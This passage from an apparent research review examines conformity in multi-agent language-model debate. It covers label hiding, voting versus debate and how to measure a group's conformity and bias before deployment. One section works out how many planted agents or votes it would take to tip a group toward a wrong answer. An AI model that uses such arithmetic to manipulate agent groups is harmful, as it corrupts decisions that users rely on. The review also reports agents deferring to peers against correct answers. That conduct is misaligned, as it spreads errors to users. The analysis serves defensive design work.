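Qwen2.5 32B deferred to its peer four times out of five when the answers were labelled as its own and its peer's, and about half the time when they were not. Removing the labels clearly reduced deference in four of the five models. If the agents are identical, the two rates without labels should differ only by chance. Llama's differ by 15.7 points, so either chance accounts for much of the gap or something still distinguished the two answers.

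For Qwen2.5 32B, hiding the labels cut switches from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but switches from wrong to right by only 14.9%. Yet accuracy after the final vote changed little in the three models Choi and colleagues checked. They argue that this is expected because hiding a name adds no evidence about the question.

Hiding the labels also prevents agents from giving more weight to a peer that knows more. When the researchers gave agents different roles, hiding the labels reduced deference to a "Doctor" from 52.2% to 34.8% and to an "Assistant" from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both roles were about 80% accurate on their own, so this test could not measure what a group loses when it ignores a real expert. The samples may also have been tiny, since the percentages match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the Doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the Assistant.

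Anonymity does not stop agents from following a large majority. De Marzo and colleagues gave peers random names, so agents had no identities to defer to, and hid each agent's own previous answer. Agents could still count how many peers held each opinion, and the researchers still measured K above 1 on many opinion pairs.

### Voting instead of debating

A vote on independent answers eliminates conformity. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared such a vote with several forms of debate, using five copies of a small model. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks that range from arithmetic to medical questions. Round counts exclude the first answers, and every debate also ended in a vote.

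| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, all peers visible, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, all peers visible, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, fewer peers visible, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate, fewer peers visible, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote was the most accurate method on average. It also needed the fewest answers of the methods with several agents, with five per question compared with fifteen for a two-round debate. Hiding some of the peers made little difference to accuracy in these tests.

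For Qwen, the advantage of voting came entirely from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate with all peers visible was right 76% of the time. Without that benchmark, both methods average about 73% for Qwen, but voting still leads by 2.5 points for Llama. Choi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 32B on two of the benchmarks and found voting about as accurate as the best debates. All these models were old by late 2026.

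Debate did slightly better than the vote in one test where the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%.

The best method may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways for a debating group to reach its final decision. Consensus rules improved performance by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting rules improved it by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

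Voting does not remove a bias that all agents share. If every agent chooses A 60% of the time, a vote among a thousand of them will almost always choose A. But the count will be about 600 to 400, so a developer can see that many agents disagreed. A debate with strong conformity could turn the same preferences into a count of 980 to 20.

### What happens to correct answers

Anything that weakens conformity could also stop correct answers from spreading. In the equation, conformity amplifies the agents' net pull, whether that pull is towards the right answer or away from it. Lowering K therefore helps on questions where most agents lean the wrong way and hurts where they lean the right way.

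Some results from *Debate or Vote* support this objection. Choi and colleagues tested two debates that held agents more closely to the majority. In one, any agent that already agreed with the majority kept its answer. In the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds with all peers visible, these rules raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%. (The paper's figure for the ordinary debate differs slightly between its two tables.)

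However, neither version did better than a simple vote, which reached 76.9%. The rules probably helped because they stopped the debate from overturning a good first majority, and a vote preserves that majority without any debate.

Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little by modelling an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. Each answer from a peer adds a ball of that answer's colour. If all agents have the same beliefs, the new balls match the existing mix on average, so the expected share of balls for the correct answer stays the same. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy was nearly flat across rounds. But average accuracy could also stay flat if debate strengthened correct majorities on some questions and incorrect ones on others.

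Other results suggest that preventing peer influence would lose few corrections. In tests by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents switched 960 times from a previously stable answer to a peer's. Preventing all of these switches would have reduced the number of right answers by only 54 overall. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, Qwen agents that revised their answers alone did better than those that debated, so preventing peer influence would have helped.

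The ideal measure would make agents resist their peers only when the peers are wrong. To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues ran a debate in which an agent that had once given the right answer could no longer change it. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This method requires an answer key, so it is only a benchmark for practical measures. Hiding labels is partly selective in this way, since it prevented more harmful switches than helpful ones in the example above.

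### Resisting planted agents

De Marzo and colleagues measured how many planted agents it takes to tip a group but did not test any defence against them. According to the equation, a defence that moved the group out of the metastable region would at least prevent lasting damage.

Voting gives the same protection against lasting effects, but it can be easier to manipulate. If each of fifty ordinary agents chooses A 60% of the time, the expected vote is 30 to 20, so eleven planted votes for B would win. In a debate with K = 2 and the same preference for A, the attacker would need fifteen planted agents. Once the planted agents are gone, they no longer affect the next vote, but the debating group stays on B.

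Hiding agents' names prevents a planted agent from claiming to be an expert, but it also keeps the others from seeing that several messages came from the same account. A system that hides names should therefore show only one answer per agent.

### Measuring a group before deployment

A developer can estimate a group's risk from a single agent. The first step is to measure the agent's response curve, as De Marzo and colleagues did, but with the prompt and group size planned for deployment. Swapping the option labels in half of the queries would show whether the agent prefers a particular word.

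The response curve then gives K and B through this formula, where P is the probability of choosing A:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2(K·m + B)

Suppose the agent chooses A 60% of the time when the list is evenly split, and 88% of the time when 70% of the peers support A. At the even split, m is 0, so B is half of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.2. At 70% support, m is 0.4, and K·0.4 + 0.2 equals half of ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.0, so K is 2. With 400 queries at each level of support, the standard error of K is about 0.2. Measuring more levels would show whether the curve has the assumed shape.

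Okawa's method of fitting K and B to debate rounds needs no separate test, but it can mistake persistence for conformity.

The last step is to compare h with the boundary of the metastable region. Here h = B/K = 0.1, which is below the boundary of 0.27 for K = 2, so the group could keep a consensus on B even though its members are biased against it. With the same h, K would have to fall to about 1.37 to rule this out, and conformity would still amplify the group's bias at that value.

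Near the boundary, small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a misaligned consensus could last. At K = 1.5, the boundary corresponds to an agent that chooses A 60% of the time when its peers are evenly split. If one prompt gives 57% and another 62%, a misaligned consensus could last under the first but not the second. With 400 queries per prompt, the standard error is about 2.5 points, too large to tell which side of the boundary either prompt is on. With 2,500 queries, it is about one point.

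De Marzo and colleagues' results differed enough between prompts to matter, so a developer should repeat the measurement after every change to the prompt or model. The prompt should also name both options, even when all the peers agree.

Tests of single agents predict a group's behavior less reliably when its members have a memory or exchange arguments, so a small test with actual groups is safer. The developer can start some groups with 90% of the agents choosing A and others with 90% choosing B. If each group keeps its starting majority, the system can hold a consensus that opposes its members' bias. The developer can then compare the groups with the same agents working alone, on questions with known answers, to see whether debate improves accuracy enough to justify that risk.
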